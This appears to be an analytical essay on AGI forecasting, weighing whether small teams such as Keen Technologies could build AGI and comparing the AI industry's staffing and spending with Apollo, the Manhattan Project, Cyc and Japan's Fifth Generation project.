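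Some of the critics' ideas would be harder to build into LLM systems. These systems mostly search through text or code, whereas LeCun wants the search to run in a learned space of encodings. An LLM's weights still stay fixed after release, so an agent's notes are a substitute for the lasting learning that Sutton wants. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning as an evolution of the present paradigm, but if it required an agent to learn without human text, hardly any of today's pretraining would be useful.

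For a forecast, how much of the existing investment would carry over to the first AGI matters more than whether that AGI counts as an LLM. Program search can be built on top of a trained model, so the companies that own the best models would have a head start. A JEPA needs new training on video, but it runs on the same chips, and those companies could copy it once someone had shown that it worked. Neither their models nor their chips would suit Overmann's design, but anyone who wanted to overtake them with it would first have to get new chips made.

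## The view that a small independent team could do it

If AGI depends mostly on a new idea, the people who build it may not work for a giant company. Supporters of this view expect the program to be short, and they think the large laboratories are all pursuing the same approach. Some also expect the right method to need very little computation. Much of the argument depends on that expectation, because a team that needs 100,000 chips can't stay small and independent for long.

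### Carmack's bet

John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), he said that AGI would take a few tens of thousands of lines of code and that one person could write them. By comparison, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, too many for one person to write.

Carmack argues from human DNA that the code for artificial general intelligence could be tens of thousands of lines long. The whole genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he attributes about 40 megabytes of that to the brain. At roughly 40 characters a line, that is a million lines of code, which would take one person about 40 years at 100 lines a working day. His lower estimate assumes that most of the brain's share is padding, and he does say it isn't tightly coded. His better evidence is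 that the core programs of systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold are only thousands of lines long, though they rely on large libraries that other people wrote.

As with Karpathy's 200-line file, the length of the program is a poor guide to how much computing power it needs. Carmack described the brain as a simple program run at massive scale. He noted that it has perhaps 500 times as many connections as GPT-3 had parameters, but he thought the real gap was much smaller because brains are slow and sloppy. He expected ordinary hardware to be good enough within a decade. He thought about half a dozen insights were still missing, and he gave a 60% chance that by 2030 a computer system would exist that most people recognised as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level.

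Carmack works outside the large laboratories because he thinks they suffer from groupthink. When OpenAI released an image generator, Google and Facebook followed within months, which he attributed to all three hiring from the same pool of academics. He compares his role to that of a random starting point in machine learning. Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so it can settle in a shallow valley when there is a deeper one elsewhere, and researchers sometimes run it from several random points to improve their chances of finding the deeper one. He also reads papers from the 1970s to the 1990s, when researchers often had too little computing power to test their ideas. He worries that large companies will stop at the first billion-dollar product on the way to AGI.

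Carmack said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating everyone at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories, and he put his chance at a couple of percent. If success is worth $1 trillion, a 2% chance is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times the $20 million that investors gave him. This is a good argument for funding many such teams, but not for expecting any one of them to succeed. Fifty teams with independent 2% chances would have a 64% chance of at least one success, but their chances are probably far from independent, since all fifty will fail if AGI needs a giant training run. The 2% may also be too optimistic, because Carmack was estimating his own chance.

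Carmack could have put up the $20 million himself, but he thought owing it to investors would keep him disciplined, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail* (2023). His first hires were a local engineer and his brother, who handles the finances. He worked at home, debugged on an ordinary desktop PC and tested models on larger machines or cloud services. He wanted to find the missing insights before spending $100 million on a warehouse full of GPUs.

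Richard Sutton joined Carmack in September 2023. Their aim is a genuine AI prototype by 2030, according to *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), an announcement from Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises. By 2025 Keen had a team of six and had gone back to Atari games, as the blog post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* describes. DeepMind's programs had beaten human players at nearly all of these games by 2020, but they played in simulators, which can pause the game while the program computes its next move. Carmack's team built a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and moves a joystick. In Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Carmack argues that only problems like these, with all the complications of physical reality, will produce robust agents. The robot is a sensible test of Sutton's ideas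 about learning from experience, but it is a long way from AGI and doesn't show whether a small team can find the missing insights.

### Byrnes and the gaming GPU

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects a brain-like method to overtake LLMs, goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), predicting that a small group will take such a method from an obscure prototype to superintelligence within two years. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks this would probably be a catastrophe, and he hopes the researchers working on it keep failing until someone knows how to make it safe.

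Byrnes takes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as proof that the method exists. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The cortex's design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be found.

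Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could run at human level and speed on something like one gaming GPU, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be less than 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform at most about 10^16 operations a second, could do that many in 23 days. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost $200,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 2 × 10^22 operations would cost about $13,000. Byrnes bases his estimates on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and other people's estimates differ by large factors.

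Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM-based systems lead to superintelligence, as implying millions of person-years for the same stretch. He thinks the estimates differ because LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, while a system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did, is useless for a long time. By the time such a system can do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it already has most of what it needs to go further.

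But the 30 person-years don't include the work of reaching that first impressive version, which Byrnes expects to be most of the job. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars on that work. So even if he is right, the small team would be finishing a job that a large research community had mostly done.

### Why nobody has found it yet

The obvious objection is that someone would have found a far better method by now if one existed, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved in 2025 after more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize. He sees no reason to assume that a proof would have to be long.

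The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. This supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for generations and still have a solution. It fits less well with his prediction that LLMs would remain helpful research tools, in the same category as a programming library. If AI systems can find deep new ideas in mathematics, they may also find the brain-like algorithm, and the large companies can run far more of them than a small team could.

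In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes admitted that LLMs could now do more than he would have guessed if forced to. He no longer said they would plateau, but he still expected them never to match people at building new concepts on top of other new concepts over months and years. He didn't think millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new training data, would invent science as humans did. The proofs of late 2026 don't settle this, because even a very hard proof is a much shorter project than developing a new field.

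He also gave a reason why large companies might overlook the right idea. A heat tile for a spacecraft does nothing for aeroplanes, so people who judge inventions by whether they improve aeroplanes will dismiss it. Similarly, a component of a brain-like system might not improve LLMs. This is a better explanation than groupthink because it applies even to open-minded researchers, but it would also protect a bad idea from criticism.

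The most detailed objections came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thought an inefficient version of the new method would come first and would need a big cluster. He therefore expected someone with a lot of computation to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argued that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM but reaching that design took many years of work.

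Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching the skilled level. If the same were true of general intelligence, a team that reached the skilled level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips to finish in the same time. He added that companies could combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make early versions useful and widely noticed sooner. Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder such a system, because a pure imitator learns to repeat what it doesn't understand, whereas a person asks what it means.

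Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain might contain something like 20 separate innovations, and a team that found five of them would already have a noticeably better AI. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but if you copy a finished one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. Either could be right about AI. If each innovation helps on its own, large companies would have plenty of warning and could buy or copy each one, but a small team could surprise them if nothing works until the last piece is in place.

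Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at "maybe 3%", or a little more if he deferred to people who disagreed with him. In the scenario as he defined it, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. Six people who rented 1,000 chips and took six months wouldn't count, so the 3% is not an estimate of how likely a small team is to reach AGI first.

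### T-shirts and pyramids

Programmers had much the same argument in June 2009, in the comments on *Why safety is not safe*, a LessWrong post about the risks of technological stagnation. One of them suspected that the missing key to AGI would "fit on a t-shirt", and that finding it would be more like a mathematician's moment of insight than like building a pyramid. His only evidence was that several huge projects had failed. He probably had Cyc in mind, since he rejected Douglas Lenat's claim that intelligence is ten million rules.

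His opponent replied that Linus Torvalds wrote only about 2% of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and that a mind should be harder to build. A third commenter said that if AGI takes both a deep insight and a pyramid, projects that have only the pyramid will fail too. The first programmer agreed that it might well take both.

That is a fair description of what happened with language models. The rule for gradient descent and the formula for attention are both short, but neither produced anything like ChatGPT until companies had built enormous data centres and collected much of the internet's text. Anyone who hopes the next breakthrough will need fewer resources has to explain why, and among the people discussed here, only Byrnes really tries to.

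Insight can also come slowly to people working alone or in small teams. Aaron Turner, a British computer scientist, has been designing an AGI since about the start of 1985, when his employer, Sinclair Research, asked him to work on AI. In 2018 he turned his own company into a one-man non-profit laboratory. *TTQ* (Turner, 2025) is mainly about what goal to give a superintelligent system, but an appendix outlines BigMom, a neurosymbolic design that doesn't use an LLM. After 40 years, his AGI is still a proposal. One case proves little, but projects like this are easy to overlook because the famous lone inventors are the ones who succeeded.

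### What small teams have achieved

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied the question more systematically in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in Nature in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. To measure how disruptive a paper was, they looked at whether later papers cited it instead of the older work it drew on, or together with that work:

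disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 10 and 30, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the paper has largely replaced its sources. If *i* is 10 and *j* is 60, the score is −0.5, and the paper looks more like a development of earlier work.

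As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, patents by 30 and software by 50. Single authors were 72% more likely than teams of five to write a paper in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, which is what Carmack says he is doing. The pattern held when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't just reflect original people preferring to work alone.

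The study supports the view that small teams are good at starting things, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can finish them. Most small-team papers disrupt nothing. If 5% of five-author papers reached the top group, only 8.6% of single-author papers would. The researchers also couldn't assign people to teams at random, so small teams may look more disruptive partly because people with risky ideas find it hard to recruit 50 colleagues. A working AGI would also be a much bigger project than a paper, requiring both a disruptive idea and a finished machine.

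The history of deep learning fits the pattern rather well. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced most of the field in 2012, had three authors. The transformer had eight. Reports on leading models now name hundreds or thousands of people:

| Work | Year | People named | Main training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 2 gaming GPUs, 5 to 6 days |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days |
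| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | Large cluster |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 290 | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 | 2,048 GPUs, under 2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 | Undisclosed |

The comparison exaggerates the change, because companies now credit people whom earlier papers left out. The three people who built AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that tens of thousands of online workers had labelled, and on Nvidia's software for its chips. Still, small groups wrote the two papers that introduced new designs, while the long author lists are on reports about large systems built from existing designs.

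In 2022, Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano argued about how long small teams could keep up, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that teams of about ten people quite often outperform organisations of more than a thousand, and that OpenAI had only about 60 people when it released GPT-3. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed that fewer than ten people there might have done the direct work on GPT-3. But he thought it was already getting implausible for ten people to catch up, because most of the work had become engineering and the differences between laboratories came mainly from how much each was willing to spend.

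Ten months later Zack Davis, another participant, counted 290 GPT-4 contributors, though the list included people in areas such as law and product management. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but he still expected many small groups to stay less than a year behind the leaders, and thought a well-organised team using AI tools might eventually overtake them. In a 2025 comment on game development, quoted by Willison, Carmack made the milder claim that AI tools would let smaller teams accomplish more. But large laboratories have the same tools, and they can use their own newest models before anyone else.

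### DeepSeek and the well-funded independents

DeepSeek is the most commonly cited recent example of a small team that caught up. It had roughly 200 staff when it released its V3 model in December 2024, and it reported that the training run cost $5.6 million. It calculated that figure from 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said that the figure leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips by 2021. Outside analysts estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion.

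DeepSeek shows that a couple of hundred good people can come close to the leaders, provided they have a great deal of hardware. It gives little support to the idea that an outsider will win with a different technology, because V3 is a transformer trained by gradient descent. DeepSeek improved the efficiency of a method that others had already shown to work, and knowing that a method works makes it easier to spend money wisely.

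Several newer laboratories have tried to combine a small staff with a large budget. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors and later chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion although it had no product. David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which works on AI that learns from experience. The company was seeking about $1 billion in early 2026. LeCun's AMI Labs raised a similar amount.

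At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent 500 million chip-hours, enough for three 60-day runs on 100,000 chips if the company spent its money on nothing else. Keen's $20 million would rent 10 million chip-hours, and Carmack wanted the money to last for years. These companies are all "independent", but only Keen is testing whether a team can manage without large amounts of money.

Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that his company had more computation for research than people assumed, because its larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers. He added that AlexNet needed two GPUs and that the transformer's inventors used no more than 64. The company had not yet released a model, so outsiders could not judge whether its research was working. Investors backed it because of Sutskever's excellent record, but he earned most of that record with the resources of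 Google and OpenAI.

### Proving the idea and keeping it

The main practical objection to the small-team view is that a team might have the right idea and still lose. It might lack the computers to show that the idea works, or a larger company might copy the idea as soon as the team had shown that it works.

AlexNet is the best example of a small team proving its point with few resources. In a public competition, it got 15.3% of the images wrong, while the next-best entry got 26.2% wrong, and the advance was clear without a larger version. A new approach to AGI could prove itself in the same way if a small system could demonstrate its advantage, for example by learning an unfamiliar game in minutes without any pretraining. This would be much harder if the method first had to learn language and general knowledge, because a small system would look weak next to a leading LLM. As Byrnes notes,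 a new method will struggle to get attention until it does something LLMs can't.

If the advantage appears only at large scale, a small team has to find a rich partner before it has much evidence that its idea works. Some well-known researchers can evidently do this, since investors have given Sutskever and LeCun billions, but an unknown programmer with the same idea probably couldn't.

Copying is the more serious problem. Google bought the three-person company of AlexNet's creators within months of their victory. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and a year later OpenAI used it for the first GPT. Secrecy hasn't helped much, because competitors know where to look once they learn that something is possible. OpenAI withheld the training method of its o1 reasoning model when it released a preview in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

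Copying would be even easier if Byrnes's numbers are right. He expects that if training takes only a handful of chips, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once they know the method. And if only 30 person-years of work remain, a company with 1,000 researchers has that much labour every 11 days. It couldn't use all of it at once, for the reasons Brooks gave, but it wouldn't need long. The small team would therefore have to keep its method secret until it had finished. It might manage this if the last stretch takes weeks, because a team with such low costs needn't publish results to attract investors. If it takes two years, someone will probably talk, or leave for a better-paid job.

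A team may make the decisive contribution even if it later loses control of its idea. Carmack allowed for this in 2023, when he said he might find two very clever things and then form a partnership or be bought.

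## How the effort compares with Apollo and other very large projects

People who think AGI is an enormous job often compare it with the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. They commonly argue that nobody has yet made a full-sized attempt at AGI, because Apollo needed 400,000 people and a leading AI company has only a few thousand. Both numbers depend heavily on who is counted.

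### Apollo's 400,000 people

The figure of 400,000 Apollo workers, used by Smithsonian Magazine and many other accounts, includes people who worked on other NASA projects. According to a NASA historical data book (2023), 411,000 people worked for the agency or its contractors in June 1965, the highest of its yearly counts. That includes people working on weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft. About 69% of the total, or 285,000 people, worked on human space flight, and some of those were building the earlier Gemini capsules. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, gives a slightly higher peak in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, with 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centres and 10,000 in universities.

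Contractors made up 92% of the 1965 total. NASA's leaders had decided early to rely on outside companies and researchers, as *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* explains, and the number of contractor employees rose tenfold in five years. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, adds that NASA also didn't want to have too many civil servants when the programme ended.

The peak was brief. NASA's June counts were above 350,000 only in 1964, 1965 and 1966. By June 1968, a year before the first landing, the count had fallen to 246,200, 40% below the peak.

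The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) reports that annual spending reached roughly $42 billion after adjusting for inflation.

Because the workforce grew and shrank so quickly, person-years are a better measure of the whole job than the peak. NASA's June counts from 1961 to 1968 add up to 2.2 million person-years for the entire agency. About 68% of its workforce was on human space flight in the years for which NASA gives the share, so a wide count for Apollo is

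2.2 million × 0.68 = 1.5 million person-years

This still includes Gemini, and it probably overstates the early years a little. Counting only scientists and engineers gives about 330,000, and counting only the civil-service posts that NASA assigned to Apollo gives 62,000. The widest count is 24 times the narrowest, though each is a reasonable measure of Apollo's size for some purpose.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was smaller but grew even faster. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that it grew from little more than discussion in 1942 to 125,310 workers in June 1944. It cost about $2 billion, or a little over $40 billion in 2025 prices. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people worked on it before the end of the war, nearly four times the peak, because so many left and had to be replaced. Construction at the Hanford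 site lost about 20% of its workers every month. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, never had more than a couple of thousand people. The whole project must have used less than 375,000 person-years of work, which is what it would have used if it had stayed at its peak for three full years.

### Counting the people who work on AI

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A chart of the company's management by Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, still gave roughly 4,500 in July. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Google DeepMind is harder to count because its parent company, Alphabet,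 doesn't report DeepMind's staff separately. The report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, and 6,000 is a reasonable guess for DeepMind's total staff. That makes 16,000 to 19,000 people at the three companies.

Some of these people sell software or do legal work, so fewer are building better models. But the count leaves out Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese laboratories and every university. It also excludes suppliers, such as the engineers who design chips at Nvidia, the factory workers who make them in Taiwan, the electricians who wire data centres, and the people paid to label data or grade a model's answers. NASA's 411,000 did include suppliers, and about a fifth of the total provided materials and supplies.

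There is no reliable headcount for AI's suppliers, but spending gives a rough idea of how many people they employ on this work. In the year to June 1965, NASA committed $5.5 billion, or about $13,400 for each of its 411,000 workers. That is roughly $160,000 today, using The Planetary Society's adjustment for inflation. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on its own staff. At $160,000 a person, a full year at that rate would pay for about 110,000 people, more than 20 times Anthropic's workforce. The real number is probably much lower, since much of the money becomes profit for chip makers, but even half as many people would be about ten times Anthropic's staff.

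By the same method, the whole industry's planned spending for 2026 would pay for more labour than all of Apollo took. At the start of that year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion on buildings and equipment, most of it for data centres. At Apollo's rate this would pay for 4 million person-years, or 2 million if half of it goes to profit and other non-labour costs. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Amazon's share also includes warehouses and nobody knows how much of a chip's price ends up as wages.

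Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which they put at $100 billion today. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in a single funding round, more than a third of Apollo's total cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, more than two and a half times Apollo's total cost. Anthropic had raised only $141 billion, so most of the money for these future purchases still has to come from customers or new investors.

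### Is AI understaffed?

| Count | Apollo, 1965 | Apollo, 1961–68 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: leading organisations' own staff | 9,400 people | 62,000 person-years | 16,000 to 19,000 people |
| Wide: suppliers included | 285,000 people | 1.5 million person-years | Perhaps 2 million person-years in one year |

The AI effort in 2026 is larger than Apollo was at its peak if we use the same kind of count for both. AI looks badly understaffed, with 1/25 as many people, if we compare Apollo's wide count of 400,000 with AI's narrow count of 16,000.

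The totals so far are closer on the narrow count. Even if the three AI companies had employed 19,000 people since the start of 2024, they would have put in only 57,000 person-years over three years, slightly fewer than NASA's own staff spent on Apollo over eight years. These figures exclude AI agents, which now do some of the work.

But much of this labour isn't going into AGI. Many of the new data centres will be used to answer customers' questions, and counting the people who build them as part of AGI research is a bit like counting everyone who builds airliners as part of aeronautical research. Rival companies also repeat each other's work. Three companies of 5,000 people that solve the same problem separately make less progress than one well-run project of 15,000.

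Someone who thinks AGI needs a different technology would count only the people working on one. Carmack's Keen Technologies had six people in 2025. LeCun's AMI Labs has a billion dollars, which is less than one day's share of the $650 billion. By this count AI research could be badly understaffed, even though the whole industry is bigger than Apollo. So whether the field has enough people depends on whether one expects the current technology to work.

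### When more people and money help

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas ask at what stage a project on the scale of Apollo could bring AGI much closer. They call this stage the runway. A field reaches it when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and can break the remaining work into well-defined engineering problems. Before then, a government would get little for its money, however much it spent.

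They explain this with the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had a list of problems, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and could give each one to a different team.

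Separate companies could work on Apollo's rocket, capsule and lander from the start, so the workforce could grow quickly without the trouble that Brooks describes in software projects. NASA could also resolve scientific unknowns by sending robots. Dreier recounts that some scientists worried astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface as if it were quicksand. NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to answer questions like this one.

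The Manhattan Project was less certain. Its leaders didn't know which method of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, so they built plants for several methods and made plutonium as well. A well-funded project can deal with that kind of uncertainty by trying every candidate method, as long as there are only a few and someone has already thought of one that works.

Levin and Maas consider three possibilities for AGI, which roughly match people's views on how much remains to be discovered. The first, which they thought most likely in 2020, is that a runway exists but researchers haven't reached it. The second is that researchers have already reached it, as people who trust in scaling believe. The third is that there's no runway, because one last insight will suddenly make AGI possible with existing machines, which is roughly what supporters of a small team hope for.

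They thought the third possibility would be surprising, because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, since they looked only at successful large projects, which by definition needed a large effort. A list of important inventions would have included AlexNet, which three people built.

Their evidence that AI hadn't reached the runway was better at the time. Almost no leading laboratory said it had a full plan for building AGI, and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that one of those companies would have funded a convincing plan if anyone had one. They estimated that a sprint would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought only a few governments could afford.

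That evidence has since reversed. Private companies now spend several times that sum, and Sam Altman has said that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. By the standard Levin and Maas used in 2020, the industry is behaving as if it were on the runway, the stage at which a very large project could greatly shorten the time to AGI.

The standard has become less useful, though, because investors can now invest in AI without believing in AGI. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in one quarter of 2026, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. An investor could expect a good return from coding agents alone. Investors and governments can also be wrong about how much of the science is finished, as Levin and Maas acknowledge.

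Some parts of AI may also be ready for a large engineering effort long before others. Companies know how to build data centres if they have the money, and they can hire many people at once to build training environments for tasks with checkable answers. But if AGI also requires a new method of continual learning, a thousand extra engineers might contribute very little to that until someone has the main idea.

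### A fixed goal and a single customer

President Kennedy announced in May 1961 that the United States would land a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. *Managing the Moon Program* records that the first landing came in July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972. Anyone could tell whether NASA had succeeded, managers could work backwards from the deadline, and the government could stop paying when the job was done. NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its planned objectives and needed no further money.

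There is no agreement on what a finished AGI system would do, so we can't say what fraction of the work remains or how many people it needs. This makes the staffing question harder than it was for Apollo. Even a shared definition might not settle it, since Sarma and colleagues find that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

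Apollo also had one customer, NASA, which could decide on a design and tell each contractor which part to build, so the contractors had no reason to run competing Moon programmes. AI companies hide results from one another and pay for the same failed experiments. Competition does keep one company's bad choice from holding back the others. But the companies all use much the same stack, as Carmack complains, so the field has less protection if that approach is wrong.

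Apollo had nothing to sell, so it depended on Congress for money. According to Webb, NASA's workforce had fallen by 190,000 from its peak by the year of the first landing. AI companies can pay for part of their research out of revenue and raise more by selling shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a sale that would bring the company between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. An AI effort can therefore last much longer than Apollo did, provided customers stay interested. But relying on revenue pulls researchers towards what customers want this year. That work might supply what AGI still requires, such as reliability in long office tasks, or it might distract from it.

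Most people who use the comparison are arguing about policy. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI. Chessen and Martell think a secret military project would concentrate power, make the public suspicious and encourage a race with China. They would prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo. It would spend part of its money on alternatives to the transformer, because private investors are spending so heavily on the transformer. Funding alternatives would help if the companies are all wrong to rely on the transformer, and it would cost little compared with what they already spend.

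But we can't infer from either precedent whether such a programme would succeed. Apollo shows that a rich country can organise hundreds of thousands of people within a few years and solve very hard engineering problems on time. It started from well-understood physics, and rockets had already put people into space. People disagree about whether AI is in a similar position, so anyone who cites Apollo as evidence that the programme would succeed is assuming that it is.

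### Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Large AI projects that missed their aims are a useful check on comparisons with successful ones. The two best known used logic and hand-written knowledge rather than today's methods.

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and later became its own company. Lenat expected that after about ten years, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn most other things by reading. By the time he died in 2023, the project had taken well over a thousand person-years and Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. It had found some paying customers, but it had never started learning on its own in the way he had hoped.

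Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan and received about $400 million in government funding. A central institute, with up to about a hundred researchers on loan from electronics companies, designed computers that would carry out many steps of logical reasoning in parallel. The larger aim was a machine that could hold a conversation, translate between languages and give expert advice. The researchers built fast parallel machines for logic, but the machines never came close to understanding everyday language. Ordinary computers were also improving so quickly that few people wanted the project's machines. In 1992 the government gave the software away.

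The project alarmed the United States, whose military research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas describe the initiative as an attempt at what we would now call AGI, and as a case in which DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. Calling it an attempt at AGI is a little generous, since the initiative's specific targets were military ones, such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots.

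All of these projects were small, but Cyc's history suggests that it lacked the right principles more than it lacked effort. Cyc used roughly a thousandth of the labour in Apollo's wide count, so a supporter could say that nobody has ever tried its approach properly. But Lenat had once claimed that intelligence is ten million rules, and Cyc passed that number of statements without the change he predicted. This isn't a perfect test of his claim, because many of those statements were simple facts and not general rules. Still, adding more statements would not have solved the main problem, which was that nobody knew how to get from a store of statements to a system that learns.

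The Fifth Generation project is a clearer case. Its engineers largely succeeded in building fast logic machines, which they could specify, but failed at the part that depended on an unsolved scientific problem. A budget ten times as large would have produced faster machines, but there's no good reason to think it would have solved that problem.

If Japan had spent the same $400 million on neural networks in 1982, that project would have failed too. There was no internet full of text to train on, and at a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, a dollar bought about 11 million times as much computing in 2022 as it did in 1982. Both approaches lacked something that money couldn't buy at the time, so the failure of Japan's project doesn't show that logic was the wrong approach and neural networks were the right one.

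Lenat's team had no measurement showing that doubling the number of statements in Cyc would bring it a predictable distance closer to learning by itself. Today's builders of language models have scaling laws, and paying customers who notice when a model improves. These are good evidence that extra effort still produces progress, though the models' current abilities could improve steadily for years without the models gaining an ability they lack altogether.

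## What current systems can and cannot do

In the second half of 2026, models did many things that sceptics had thought deep learning couldn't do, mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer. Such results are the best evidence about how general the models are.

### Mathematics and physics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a formula's estimate. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

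The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Claude also had human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

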